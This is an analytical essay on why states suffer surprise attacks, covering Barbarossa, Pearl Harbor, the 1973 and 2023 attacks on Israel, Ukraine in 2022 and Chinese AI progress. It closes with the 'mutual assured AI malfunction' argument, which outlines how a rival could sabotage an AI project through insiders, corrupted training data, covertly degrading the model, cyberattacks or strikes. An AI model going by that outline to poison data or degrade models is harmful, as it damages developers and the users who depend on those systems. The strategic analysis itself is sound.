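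Michael Handel, a founder of academic intelligence studies, emphasised that deception and risk help an attacker in this position. The Germans couldn't conceal their troops, so they spread false stories that the units were resting or preparing to invade Britain out of reach of British bombers. They also encouraged rumours that Hitler would make demands before he attacked. Barton Whaley argued in *Codeword Barbarossa* (1973) that these rumours made Stalin confident of the wrong answer, rather than just adding noise. If he expected an ultimatum first, he could see the troops massing and still think he had time to negotiate.

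Handel also pointed out the paradox that the more reckless an attack looks, the less the victim prepares for it, and the less reckless it becomes. Suppose an attacker would gain 100 by succeeding and lose 100 by failing, and values peace at zero. It has a 10 per cent chance of success against an alert defender and a 70 per cent chance against an unprepared one. Attacking is then worth −80 on average against the alert defender and +40 against the unprepared one. A defender who stays off alert because it thinks only a fool would attack therefore makes the attack worthwhile.

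In this example, the attacker should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-three chance that the defender is on alert. The defender therefore doesn't have to be on alert all the time, as long as the attacker can't tell when it is. But an attacker that can watch the defender's bases may wait for a day when the defender isn't on alert.

Stalin had good reasons to think an invasion would be reckless. Germany was still fighting Britain, and fighting on two fronts had gone badly for it in the First World War. Hitler accepted this risk because he expected to defeat the Soviet Union within months. Invading was a mistake for Germany, as Stalin believed, but he was wrong to infer that Hitler wouldn't do it.

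Some of Stalin's scepticism was reasonable. Churchill wanted the Soviet Union in the war and might have sent his warning whether or not it was true. Soviet intelligence had reported several possible dates for the German invasion, including 15 May, and these had passed without an attack. But when an agent in the German air ministry reported in mid-June that preparations were complete, Stalin scrawled an obscene reply and called the source a disinformer.

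It is hard to say how much the deception contributed. Stalin's army was being reorganised, and he feared that a full mobilisation would provoke the war he was trying to delay. He might have held back even if he had thought there was an even chance of invasion. His commanders issued an alert only on the night of the attack, too late for many units, and still ordered troops not to respond to provocations. Pearce argues in *Strategic Blindness* that cases like this are not really intelligence failures, because leaders received credible warnings and chose not to act on them.

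### Blaming particular officials

Uri Bar-Joseph, an Israeli scholar of intelligence, thinks that explaining surprise attacks by noise and human psychology can excuse people who did their jobs badly. He argues that all analysts have biases, but some close their minds earlier than others or withhold information from their superiors. His main example is Israel in 1973, where he blames a few senior officers. If he is right, changing the person in charge should sometimes prevent a surprise, even if the organisation stays the same.

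Stalin is probably the clearest case for this explanation. He alone could order the Soviet Union to mobilise, and officials were afraid to contradict him. In March 1941 Filipp Golikov, the head of military intelligence, sent him a report with largely accurate details of the German plans, but advised him to treat talk of war that spring as disinformation, probably from the British. Another Soviet leader might have insisted on a more honest assessment, although he would still have had to worry about provoking Hitler.

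Pearl Harbor is harder to blame on one person. The first official inquiry accused Kimmel and Short of dereliction of duty. According to the NSA, an army board later censured two generals in Washington for not keeping Short fully informed, and a naval court cleared Kimmel and blamed Stark. *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short*, a 1995 review for the Defense Department, concluded that many people shared the responsibility. These inquiries had different evidence and institutional loyalties, but their disagreement also suggests that replacing any one person would not have prevented the disaster. A more cautious admiral in Hawaii would still have lacked Magic, and better-informed planners in Washington would still have had to overcome Kimmel's expectation that Japan would strike elsewhere.

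### Did the victims really have a warning?

Ariel Levite, the most prominent of the revisionists, argued that earlier researchers had mistaken scattered hints for real warning, and that Pearl Harbor happened largely because the United States lacked high-quality intelligence about the Japanese plan. If he was right, studies of noise and bias don't show what officials would have done with strong evidence, because they only explain how officials mishandled weak evidence.

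Parker's history gives this argument considerable support. Between early September and 4 December 1941, American stations intercepted 26,581 Japanese naval messages. The U.S. Navy had put most of its codebreakers and linguists to work on diplomatic messages, and it could not read JN-25, the main Japanese naval code, in time to be useful. It did not decrypt and translate the surviving messages until 1945 and 1946.

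Those messages described Japanese carriers practising torpedo attacks on anchored ships and loading extra fuel for a long voyage. They also showed the attack force gathering in the remote Kuril Islands. Together, they pointed to a naval target far from Japan's other objectives, though Parker acknowledges that the evidence for some of the force's movements was not definitive.

Without this information, the Americans relied on traffic analysis, which tries to track ships from the patterns of their radio messages. Japan changed its call signs on 1 November, which made this much harder. In late November the American unit in the Philippines reported that Japan's main carriers were still in home waters, but the attack force was setting out from the Kurils for Hawaii. Kimmel therefore had less information about the carriers than the number of warnings implies, and some of it was wrong.

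Dahl's *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) goes further than Levite by comparing failures with successes. Dahl finds that governments prevent attacks when they have precise, tactical intelligence and leaders willing to listen. General warnings that a rival is hostile seldom help much, because leaders cannot tell from them what to do. In the table of alarms above, precise intelligence is like the single source that rarely gives false alarms, and a general warning is like the ordinary source.

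The Battle of Midway in June 1942 is the usual comparison with Pearl Harbor. By then American codebreakers could read parts of JN-25, and they learned that Japan was planning to attack a place it called AF. They suspected AF was Midway, an American base northwest of Hawaii. To check, they had the base send an uncoded message saying it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese report that AF had a water problem. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who had replaced Kimmel, trusted their forecast and placed three carriers in ambush. His forces sank all four carriers in the Japanese strike force.

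Both of Dahl's conditions changed between the two battles. According to Strategic Studies Quarterly, Dahl thinks the main difference was that Nimitz was receptive to warnings. But Burkett (2017), a CIA historian, reads Dahl as saying that the failure at Pearl Harbor was mainly a failure to collect enough specific intelligence. Bar-Joseph and Rose McDermott attribute the difference to individuals, which fits with Nimitz having kept Kimmel's intelligence officer. However, Nimitz could read Japanese messages that Kimmel couldn't, and he was already at war, so he needed much less persuading that Japan might attack. The comparison shows that surprise is avoidable, but not which of these changes mattered most.

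Dahl also lists 227 unsuccessful plots and attacks against American targets from 1987 to 2012. The list is useful because most research on warning covers only the failures. It mainly concerns terrorism, though, and while a precise tip can let police stop a plot by arresting a few people, it isn't enough by itself to stop an invading army.

Burkett also objects that Dahl's theory is difficult to disprove. If leaders reject a correct warning, he says, Dahl blames the agency for not making it clear or specific enough, and anyone can say after a failure that a more precise warning would have worked. Dahl admits that he may be expecting too much of intelligence agencies, but replies that an attack does just as much harm when someone has correctly predicted it.

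### Why surprise attracts the weaker side

These explanations are more about victims than attackers. In *Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz builds on Handel's work to explain both. Normally, a weaker state that attacks a stronger one has to fight forces that can defeat it. Surprise briefly removes the stronger side's ability to respond, so the attacker mostly has to manage timetables and transport, and can do things that would be impossible against an alert enemy.

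The effect of surprise wears off quickly. At Pearl Harbor, the Japanese lost nine planes in the first wave and 20 in the second, when the defenders were ready to shoot. On 11 September 2001, the hijackers of three aircraft reached their targets. Passengers on the fourth learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the plane crashed in a field.

A weaker state therefore has more reason than a strong one to stake everything on surprise. A strong state can usually win by wearing its enemy down, and it may prefer to announce its intentions in the hope that the enemy will give in. In *Michael Handel, October 7, and The Theory of Surprise*, Wirtz (2024) argues that the same difference in power makes the strong side easier to surprise. Its analysts judge a rival's plan by asking whether it could succeed against their own forces on full alert. They may correctly conclude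 that it couldn't, but forget that their forces are not on full alert and fail to consider what the enemy could do with an unopposed first move. Wirtz applies this argument to the Hamas attack of 2023.

Analysts can also dismiss warnings of an attack because the rival's plan really is bad. Before the Tet Offensive in 1968, American analysts had information that the North Vietnamese and their allies hoped to start a popular uprising in South Vietnam. Most analysts dismissed it because they correctly believed that the South Vietnamese would not rise up, but the offensive went ahead anyway. To warn of such an attack, an analyst has to convince superiors that the enemy is about to make a mistake.

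Wirtz's theory predicts that the attacker will do well at first and badly later, because surprise doesn't change the underlying balance of power. Japan's war fits this pattern. *Backfire* (2011), Helfstein's comparison of surprise attacks between 1950 and 1990, similarly found that attackers usually caught their opponents unprepared but rarely achieved their strategic aims. Surprise did not stop the victims from fighting back or make the wars less deadly.

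The claim that surprise attracts mainly the weak is less certain. Germany had the more effective army in June 1941 but still relied heavily on surprise. Israel destroyed most of Egypt's air force on the ground in 1967, in a war it was probably strong enough to win anyway. Wirtz allows for this by arguing only that weaker states are more likely to choose plans that fail without surprise. To test that properly, researchers would need to count the plans that weak states considered and rejected.

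### Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022

Before Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022, the United States had unusually good warning. In November 2021 it sent William Burns, the director of the CIA, to Moscow to tell the Russian government that the United States knew about the preparations. By early December American officials were telling newspapers that Russia might attack early in the new year with up to 175,000 troops. They shared intelligence with allies, publicly accused Russia of planning to film a fake Ukrainian attack as a pretext, and warned in mid-February that an invasion could begin at any time. Commercial satellite photographs let the public see much of the build-up.

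Britain agreed with the Americans, but many other governments doubted them. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of the French armed forces, later told *Le Monde* that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would mean enormous losses for Russia, which had other options. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road. In January, President Volodymyr Zelensky had publicly asked western leaders not to cause panic.

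Noise explains little of this disagreement, since everyone could see the troops. The governments differed over what Vladimir Putin intended to do with them, and their expectations explain that difference much better. The French thought an invasion would be foolish and inferred that Putin wouldn't order one, as the CIA had reasoned about Khrushchev in 1962. The French were right about how much Russia would lose. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion but thought Kyiv might fall within days. Understanding Ukraine's strength could therefore have made a government more likely to misjudge what Putin would do.

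Some officials also had some reason to doubt the warnings. Russia had massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn some of them, so the second build-up could have been another bluff. American claims about Iraqi weapons before the 2003 war had been wrong, which made allies less willing to trust Washington. Russia also misled observers by announcing a partial withdrawal nine days before it attacked. Officials in several governments misjudged the situation, so it is difficult to blame the error on a few incompetent individuals.

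The case is hard for Levite to explain, because many people disbelieved a warning that was both detailed and correct. He could reply that some of them saw only Washington's conclusions, not the secret sources behind them. An American official who had read an intercepted order had different evidence from a French official who had heard about it. This would also explain why publishing intelligence persuaded fewer people than Washington hoped.

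Besides disbelief, Ukraine had an economic reason to delay. Zelensky later told the *Washington Post* that preparing the public openly for war would have cost the economy $7 billion a month. At that rate, four months of alarm would have cost $28 billion, even if Russia had been bluffing. This illustrates Betts's point about remedies, that a leader may take a warning seriously and still decide that an obvious response would do too much damage.

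Precise intelligence still had some value. Burns reportedly warned Zelensky in January that Russia planned to seize Hostomel airport, near Kyiv, and use it to fly in troops. Russian helicopters landed soldiers there on the first morning, but Ukrainian forces counterattacked and the airlift did not take place. Ukraine had also moved some of its aircraft and air defences shortly before the first missiles struck. The early American warnings had also given allies time to send anti-tank weapons and agree on sanctions.

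None of this prevented the invasion. Russia was stronger than Ukraine and, unlike the weaker attackers Wirtz describes, did not need complete surprise. President Biden had also said in December that he would not send American troops to fight in Ukraine. Putin knew the United States had discovered his plans but didn't expect it to stop him.

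## Does superiority make a leader complacent and easier to surprise?

Wirtz argues that analysts in a strong state dismiss an enemy's plan if it would fail against their own forces on full alert. Complacency is a more familiar explanation for the same mistake. The leader knows it is stronger, so it watches and prepares less carefully than it should. This explanation applies only if confidence in its superiority is what made the leader less vigilant. A leader that neglects its border because it has run out of money, or because its ministers are fighting each other, may suffer a surprise attack without having been complacent.

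The reasons officials give for expecting peace help show whether superiority made them complacent. They may think that a rival cannot attack, would not dare to, or does not want to. The first two beliefs depend on the leader's strength, but the third does not, because a weak government can mistake a hostile neighbour for a contented one as easily as a strong government can.

A stronger country can have good reason to be less vigilant. Suppose that going on alert costs a country 2 a week and would reduce the damage from an attack from 100 to 20. The alert is worthwhile if the chance of an attack that week is above 2 ÷ 80, or 2.5 per cent. A stronger country might suffer half as much damage in either case, so if an alert costs it the same, it should go on alert only above 5 per cent. If both put the chance at 3.5 per cent, only the weaker country will be ready. The stronger one is easier to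 surprise, but it has made a sensible choice. People who accuse leaders of complacency usually mean that strength distorts a leader's estimate of the danger, which is a worse problem. For example, a country might put the chance at 1 per cent when the evidence points to 10.

If superiority makes leaders complacent, we should see officials cite their own strength as a reason to expect peace. We should also see them watch a weak enemy less closely than an equally hostile strong one.

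### Israel's confidence in 1973

In 1973 Israeli military intelligence, known as Aman, believed that Egypt would not try to retake Sinai until it had enough air power to support a major ground attack, and that Syria would not attack without Egypt. Israelis called these assumptions "the concept". After the war, the official Agranat Commission inquiry concluded that Aman had ample warning but disregarded it until the morning of the attack because it did not fit the concept (Hanauer and Connell, *Political Priorities, Poor Intelligence Tradecraft, and the Suppression of Dissenting Views*, US Institute for Defense Analyses, 2024).

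The concept was partly a belief about Israeli superiority, since Egypt lacked air power only in comparison with Israel. But good evidence also supported it. Ashraf Marwan, an Egyptian official who spied for Israel, had reported that Egypt was waiting for long-range bombers and missiles that could reach Israeli airfields and cities. This was probably Egyptian policy until late 1972, when Sadat decided to fight a limited war with the weapons he had. Aman's main error was to keep believing the concept after Egypt's policy had changed, and a weaker country with the same spy could have made the same error.

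Israeli leaders also trusted Aman, their intelligence service, to warn them in time. Its head, General Eli Zeira, had led them to expect at least 48 hours' notice, enough to start calling up the reservists who made up most of the army. Fewer than 500 soldiers were holding the forts along the Suez Canal when the Egyptians crossed. Such confidence can do more harm than confidence in aircraft or tanks, because officials who expect a clear signal before any attack can set aside every ambiguous one.

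Israel's superiority cannot fully explain its slow response in October 1973, because it was about as superior that May, when it responded sooner. Egypt made threatening preparations that spring, and the Israeli army called up some reservists although Zeira thought war unlikely. No attack came. In October he gave the same judgement about similar preparations, and his superiors waited much longer to act. They had seen him proved right in May, which gave them a reason to trust him that was unrelated to Israel's strength.

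Bar-Joseph told Milshtein (2026), in *50 years and one day*, that many people in Aman, Israel's military intelligence directorate, had warned of the danger and that Zeira ignored them. Israel's leaders were overconfident but still paying attention. Milshtein, a former Israeli intelligence officer, says they were holding urgent discussions about a possible attack just before the war.

### The attack plan Israel didn't believe

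Hamas killed more than 1,200 people and kidnapped 251 in its attack on Israel on 7 October 2023, according to Jewish Insider's *Stuck in a ‘campaign between wars,’ Israel lost sight of its enemy* (2025). Ynet's *'Jericho Wall': IDF dismissed repeated warnings* reports that Israeli intelligence had found an early version of Hamas's plan in 2018 and a more detailed one in May 2022. The second version, a 40-page document that the army code-named Jericho Wall, called for an attack on a Jewish holiday or the sabbath, in which drones would destroy cameras and communications equipment before fighters attacked bases and villages. Hamas attacked on a Saturday that was also a holiday and followed the plan almost exactly.

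Most of the senior officers who discussed the plan thought it described the force that Hamas wanted to build, not an operation it was about to carry out. In the most extreme scenario prepared by Southern Command, which was responsible for the Gaza border, several dozen attackers crossed in six to eight places. The army later counted more than 5,000 people who crossed from Gaza that day. Soldiers had trained for the smaller threat. Ben Kimon (2026), in *IDF probe*, reports that troops at the Paga outpost, where 18 died, had never practised defending it against a large-scale assault. A senior officer told Ynet that the General Staff had classed Hamas as a "terror army" a few years earlier, but the army kept planning as if it faced a smaller terrorist group.

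Some of the reasons for dismissing Hamas's attack plan depended on Israeli strength. In JNS's *I was caught by surprise on Oct. 7*, a former lieutenant colonel in Israeli military intelligence recalls a deep-rooted assumption that Israel's enemies would not deliberately start a war because they understood how much stronger Israel was. JNS's *IDF presents internal probes of Oct 7 failures* reports that, after 11 days of fighting in May 2021, the army concluded that Hamas had suffered heavy losses and would avoid major action. DW reports that Hamas had considered carrying out its plan during that conflict.

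Israel also relied too much on its ability to detect an attack, as it had in 1973. Hanauer and Connell report that in 2021 Unit 8200, which intercepts communications, stopped covering Gaza overnight and at weekends. It also stopped listening to Hamas's handheld radios, which its officers considered a waste of effort. The attack began at 6:29 on a Saturday morning, and the attackers coordinated it with handheld radios. Earlier, a credible source in Gaza had told Shin Bet, the domestic security service, to expect an attack in the week after Yom Kippur. Managers did not pass the warning on because they thought they would receive more intelligence if an attack were really close.

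Ynet's *October 7* describes five warnings that reached the army the night before the attack. Dozens of Hamas members activated Israeli SIM cards, rocket and anti-tank units moved, and senior Hamas figures behaved suspiciously. Israeli intelligence also detected Mohammed Deif, Hamas's military chief, entering an underground shelter. Officials explained away each warning separately, as Jervis and Kam would expect. Some of their explanations were reasonable, since Hamas members had also activated such SIM cards during earlier exercises.

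Israel had allowed money from Qatar into Gaza and let more Gazans work in Israel, and many officials also thought Hamas would not risk losing these benefits. Hamas encouraged this belief by publicly seeking a ceasefire while it prepared to attack, according to Ynet's *How Hamas outsmarted Israel*. In September 2023 the army set up "red teams" to challenge its assumptions about Hamas, but they largely agreed with the prevailing view that Yahya Sinwar, the Hamas leader in Gaza, was behaving pragmatically.

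Israeli officials had good reason to think that a large attack would be disastrous for Hamas. Raad Saad, who turned the idea into a detailed plan, expected the Israeli response to devastate Gaza and destroy Hamas, and he opposed going ahead. Ynet reports that this disagreement led to his removal. Israeli analysts shared Saad's view of the balance of power but wrongly assumed that it would restrain Sinwar.

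### Why Israel watched Gaza less closely

Herzi Halevi, who commanded the army at the time, gives a simpler explanation in JNS's *Oct. 7 was ‘preventable failure,’ but there was ‘absolutely no betrayal’*. He says Israel put Iran first, Hezbollah (the armed group in Lebanon) second and Hamas third. On the day of the attack, the army had 35 battalions in the West Bank and three on the Gaza border. Two days earlier, it had moved two commando companies, about 100 soldiers, from Gaza to the West Bank.

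Violence in the West Bank had been rising, so giving Hamas a lower priority was not necessarily complacent. But Halevi adds that Hamas came third because the army didn't know it was planning an operation on this scale. The low priority was partly a result of the mistaken assessment, and it made the mistake harder to correct because Israel collected less information about Hamas.

Domestic politics mattered too. Settlers in the West Bank were an important constituency for parties in Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu's coalition, so the government had a political reason to protect them first. Hanauer and Connell also quote Netanyahu telling members of his party in 2019 that supporting Hamas helped prevent a Palestinian state by keeping Gaza separate from the West Bank. This policy gave the government a reason to believe that Hamas was manageable, whether or not Israel was stronger.

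The army's hierarchy stopped some warnings from reaching the top. Border sentries, most of them young women, reported people studying the fence with maps. One commander threatened a sentry with a court martial if she kept talking about "nonsense". An intelligence officer known as V. warned that Hamas had practised its plan and could carry it out, but a lieutenant colonel replied that this sounded imaginary. Halevi has said he did not know about Jericho Wall until after the attack.

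These habits may not depend on confidence. Gordon and Rubinstein (2026) report in *Israel is repeating failures that led to October 7, report warns* that the October Council, a group of bereaved families and survivors, found that personnel still feared raising warnings in 2026. If that is right, officers continued to discourage dissent after the attack had shattered their confidence. The council relies on testimony from soldiers and officials and is campaigning for an independent inquiry, so its findings are not neutral. They do, however, fit the view that rank and fear were a separate problem.

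The former lieutenant colonel's comparison of Hamas with Israel's other enemies helps to separate these causes. He says Aman officers held Hamas in contempt and underestimated it more than they did Hezbollah or Iran. A stable network of analysts and collectors followed Lebanon and challenged one another's conclusions, while only a small group followed Gaza. The same army, hierarchy and government were responsible for both, so they cannot fully explain why Israel watched Hezbollah more closely. It probably did so because it saw Hamas as the weaker enemy.

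The comparison is still imperfect, because Hezbollah had far more rockets than Hamas, and Israel had reason to watch it more closely even without contempt for Hamas. The writer also commanded the branch that analysed Hezbollah, so he might think it did better work than the analysts covering Hamas. Hezbollah did not launch a similar surprise attack, so nobody knows whether his branch would have predicted one.

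The official reviews found several reasons why Hamas surprised Israel. Lappin's *Doctrine of deterrence enabled IDF blindness* reports that a panel led by retired general Sami Turgeman examined 25 earlier inquiries and interviewed 80 officials. The panel identified six main causes, including mistaken ideas about Hamas, poor organisational culture and bad decisions on the final night, but did not blame a lack of intelligence, according to Israel National News. Ynet's account supports that conclusion. Hamas came close to attacking in April 2022, a month before Israel obtained the detailed plan. An attack then would probably have surprised Israel, and the attack 18 months later did so even though Israel had the plan.

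Bar-Joseph blames Zeira for much of the 1973 failure but says the 2023 failure involved most of Aman. Retired general Roni Numa, who leads the inquiry into Jericho Wall, says that for nearly a decade the army failed to understand Hamas's plans (Israel National News, *This is how the intelligence failure happened*). Three chiefs of staff led the army between 2018 and the attack, so one arrogant officer cannot be responsible for the whole failure.

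The army finished its own investigations in October 2026. Its chief, Eyal Zamir, honoured V. and said the army was now building its strategy around readiness for a surprise war, according to JNS's *IDF chief says Oct. 7 probes concluded, vows larger military* (2026). We would expect a complacent army to react this way to a shock, but any army would probably become more careful after such an attack, whatever caused the failure.

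### The first Soviet atomic bomb

A leader can also misjudge how quickly a rival is catching up. The United States was the only nuclear power until the Soviet Union tested a bomb on 29 August 1949. The American intelligence report *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* had given mid-1950 as the earliest remotely possible date and mid-1953 as the most probable. *CIA Missed Stalins Bomb*, a CIA history, says another report repeated this forecast five days before the test. According to the National Security Archive, a research library in Washington, CIA analysts repeated the 1953 date on 20 September, three weeks after the explosion and three days before President Truman announced it.

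Some influential Americans underestimated the Soviet Union because they thought so highly of American industry. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb programme, believed the Soviets might need 20 years to build a bomb. But in 1946 the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who also lived in the United States, estimated that a determined country could do it in about five, which was much closer to the truth. So American superiority did not have to produce a bad forecast.

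The official forecast also had technical reasons. In a declassified memo from the National Security Archive, an official wrote that analysts had definite proof of a large Soviet programme to make heavy water, which some nuclear reactors use. They calculated that if the Soviets relied only on heavy-water reactors, they could not make enough plutonium for a bomb before mid-1951. The first Soviet production reactor used graphite, so the calculation, even if sound, did not apply to it.

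Soviet secrecy made such mistakes hard to detect, and poor organisation made them worse. Purified calcium is useful for making uranium metal, and CIA agents had obtained details of its production in the Soviet zone of Germany, but the analysts failed to consider those details. The analysts did acknowledge their uncertainty, and in one estimate the CIA warned that any attempt to predict Soviet production ten years ahead was "at best educated guesswork".

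The United States had also developed a system for detecting distant nuclear explosions, and on 3 September an American aircraft collected radioactive particles from the Soviet bomb. The forecast was badly wrong, but the country had prepared for being wrong. A leader can therefore be too confident about the date of a rival's test without being complacent in general.

### Was anyone complacent about Chinese AI?

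DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. A week later, shares in the American chip designer Nvidia fell 17 per cent in a day, cutting its value by almost $600 billion. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* describes DeepSeek as the first company to upend global stock markets by proving that Chinese models could challenge the American lead.

Some prominent people had expected a larger gap. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said in May 2024 that the United States was probably two or three years ahead of China in AI. By the end of that year, before R1 came out, he said China had caught up remarkably quickly. DeepSeek had previewed R1 in November and released V3, the model it built R1 on, in December. R1 came out about four months after OpenAI's comparable o1-preview, a lag at the short end of the range that Epoch AI has measured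 for Chinese models. People who followed these releases closely had less reason to be surprised than investors did.

Investors were also reacting to the reported cost of training. DeepSeek said that V3's final training run cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and experiments. If good models were that cheap to train, AI companies might need fewer of Nvidia's chips. An investor could misjudge the demand for chips without having thought that Chinese researchers were incompetent.

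American companies and officials had shown little sign of relaxing. The day after R1's release, OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate, a plan to spend up to $500 billion on data centres. The American government had restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022 and repeatedly tightened the rules. These actions show that American companies and officials were worried about their lead, even if they misjudged its size.

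In July 2026 Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, caused another surprise. According to the Korea Times, its capabilities were close to those of American models, and it ranked third in the world on an Artificial Analysis index. By September newer models had pushed it down to ninth. The second surprise is harder to excuse because R1 had already shown how close a Chinese company could get, and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, had drawn comparisons with the best American models only a month before K3.

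The Korea Times says K3 took "Silicon Valley" by surprise, without identifying anyone whose forecast was wrong. A useful test would compare K3 with predictions made before July about how far the best Chinese model would trail. K3's ranking doesn't show the size of the gap, because the third-best model could be one month behind the best or eight. Even if most forecasters expected too large a gap, complacency would be a convincing explanation only if those most confident in American superiority made the largest errors or paid the least attention to China.

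### Dependence on advanced systems

Even a leader that stays alert may be vulnerable because it depends on the technology that puts it ahead. In *Digitally-Enabled Warfare*, the political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider (2016) calls this the capability-vulnerability paradox. Digital systems help a modern army find targets and coordinate its forces, but the army may become unable to fight well without them. CNAS (2016), the think tank that published the study, explains that the United States might then either suffer a crippling first strike or have to strike first to preserve its digital capabilities.

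Suppose a rival has a force with a strength of 80 and can disable the leader's network by striking first.

| Leader's force | Strength with the network | Strength without it | Can the rival win by striking first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does not use a network | 100 | 100 | No |
| Uses a network but has a good backup | 150 | 100 | No |
| Depends on a network | 200 | 60 | Yes |

The third force is the strongest while everything works, but it is the only one that the rival can beat. Its commanders may know this and watch the rival constantly. Knowing this could even make a crisis more dangerous, because it gives them a reason to attack before they lose the network.

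Schneider argues that the danger depends on how heavily a state relies on a technology and how easily an adversary can exploit its weaknesses. In the example, the leader could train its troops to fight without the network, which would increase the 60 in the last row, or protect the network so well that the rival could not disable it. Both remedies cost money, and the first may mean accepting a less capable force in normal conditions.

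The barrier around Gaza shows how dependence and complacency can combine. Israel spent $1.5 billion on a wall with movement sensors and remote-controlled machine guns, partly so it would need fewer soldiers on the border. Part of the barrier ran underground to block tunnels, and Saad designed Jericho Wall in response to it. Hamas studied the sensors and quickly disabled them when it attacked.

Losing the sensors did so much harm because the army depended on them. Complacency would explain a failure to prepare for that loss, but Hanauer and Connell say it is unclear whether anyone had assessed the sensors' vulnerability or planned for losing them. Numa found a similar faith in technology elsewhere in the army. He was shocked that some serious people thought speech-to-text software could replace listeners who understood Arabic and the local culture.

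There is less evidence that dependence by itself makes rivals start wars. American forces have relied heavily on satellites since the 1991 Gulf War. China destroyed one of its own satellites in a test in 2007, and Russia did so in 2021, but neither has destroyed an American one. Disabling American satellites would start a war with a country that could still retaliate. A state is probably most tempted to attack satellites when it already expects to fight. For example, Russia was the stronger side and had already decided on war when it disrupted a commercial satellite network that Ukraine's armed forces used, about an hour before it invaded in 2022.

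### Frightened leaders and surprised laggards

If superiority usually made leaders complacent, they would tend to underestimate their rivals. The United States did this before the first Soviet nuclear test, but in the 1950s it made large overestimates.

| What American intelligence tried to predict | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| First Soviet atomic bomb | Probably mid-1953 | August 1949 |
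| Soviet long-range bombers in 1960 | About 800 | Fewer than 200 |
| Soviet long-range missiles in mid-1961 | 140 to 200 | 4 |

Americans called the second and third supposed threats the bomber gap and the missile gap. The United States had well over a thousand nuclear-capable bombers during this period, so it was the superior power when it exaggerated Soviet strength, but Americans did not feel superior. Soviet secrecy left room for frightening guesses, and Sputnik had shown that the Soviet Union could build powerful rockets. The US Air Force also tended to give the highest estimates, and it stood to receive more bombers and missiles if people believed those estimates. Photographs from spy planes and satellites eventually proved the estimates wrong.

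Weaker states can be surprised too. On 13 June 2025 Israel attacked Iran and killed several of its most senior commanders in the first strikes. Iranian leaders had little reason to feel superior, because Israel had badly damaged Iran's air defences the previous October. But American and Iranian negotiators were due to meet two days later, and Iranian officials reportedly misjudged Israel's intentions and timing, thinking it would wait for the talks.

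In 1967, Egypt moved troops into Sinai and closed the Straits of Tiran to Israeli ships, and President Gamal Abdel Nasser told his commanders to expect an Israeli air attack within days. On 5 June, after Egypt's dawn patrols had landed, Israeli pilots destroyed most of the Egyptian air force on the ground. Israel had the more effective forces, but some Egyptian commanders were confident that they could withstand an attack and win. Overconfidence may therefore have contributed to the surprise even though Egypt wasn't ahead. In the 1950s, by contrast, the United States was ahead but not confident. A state's confidence in its superiority may predict its vigilance better than its actual superiority does.

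### What a list of surprises leaves out

A list of strong states that suffered surprise attacks would be weak evidence that superiority makes leaders complacent. Many of their officials had said something overconfident beforehand, but officials also say such things in years without an attack, and nobody quotes them later. The list would also have the selection problem that Fearon found in studies of crises, because it would leave out leaders whose alertness may have prevented an attack.

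Comparing attacks on strong states with attacks on weak ones would not solve this problem, because attackers choose when to attack. Suppose 100 strong defenders and 100 weak ones each have a rival that wants to attack, and 30 defenders in each group are off guard at any time. A rival will attack a strong defender only when it is off guard, but will attack a weak one regardless.

| | Strong defenders | Weak defenders |
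|---|---|---|
| Off guard | 30 of 100 | 30 of 100 |
| Attacks | 30 | 100 |
| Surprise attacks | 30 | 30 |
| Share of attacks that are surprises | 100% | 30% |

Strong and weak defenders are equally vigilant in this example, but every attack on a strong defender is a surprise, while most attacks on weak ones are not. A researcher who looked only at attacks would wrongly conclude that strength had made defenders complacent.

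A better study would measure vigilance directly, including in years without an attack. Researchers could record how many analysts were assigned to each rival, how many hours of the week they covered and how often troops practised for a large attack. They could see whether these fell as a country's lead grew, after allowing for its budget and other threats. Comparing how one agency treats several enemies, as the former Israeli officer did, would help to rule out differences in national culture and politics. The comparison would be more convincing if researchers chose the enemies without knowing which had later attacked.

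Researchers could also test for complacency in AI by regularly asking Americans and Chinese to forecast how many months apart their countries' best models will be in a year. If leads cause complacency, Americans should overestimate their lead more often than they underestimate it, and those who believe it is largest should spend the least effort following Chinese work.

An experiment could help show whether a lead causes complacency. The stronger players in March and Sahm's lotteries hardly reduced their spending, but they had no need to watch for an attack. Researchers could randomly assign players a small or large lead, give them the same chance of being attacked, and let them pay for information about their rivals. An attack would have to cost every player the same amount, because otherwise players with large leads might sensibly buy less information. If they still bought less, and underestimated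 the danger even when they had the same evidence as everyone else, their confidence would probably be the reason.

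## Would a lead in AI deter sabotage and attack, or invite them?

A state losing an AI race could try to stop the leader by sabotaging its training runs or bombing its data centres. According to the popular argument, a large lead would make such attacks look pointless. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) predict in *Superintelligence Strategy* that rivals would attack to keep such a lead from forming. They also think the threat of attack could be useful, because it would discourage any state from trying to dominate the others with AI.

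### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks and colleagues consider a state that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI that is vastly better than people at nearly every intellectual task, while its rivals are well behind. If that state loses control of the system, everyone is in danger. If it keeps control, it may be able to disarm its rivals, for example by using AI to find the submarines that carry their nuclear missiles. Because the rivals are in danger either way, Hendrycks and colleagues expect them to disable the project before it is finished. A government that foresees this should decide that the project isn't worth attempting. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction, the idea that neither nuclear superpower would start a war that would destroy both.

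They describe how a rival could escalate. It would begin by spying on the developer's offices and employees' phones. It could then bribe or blackmail insiders, or hack in, to corrupt the training data or quietly make the model worse. They compare this to Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. If covert methods failed, the rival could openly launch cyberattacks on the data centre's cooling or power supply, then use missiles, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI. They think missiles would probably be unnecessary.

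Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is mainly deterrence by denial, but the laggard is the one deterring the leader, and its threat is meant to prevent the lead.

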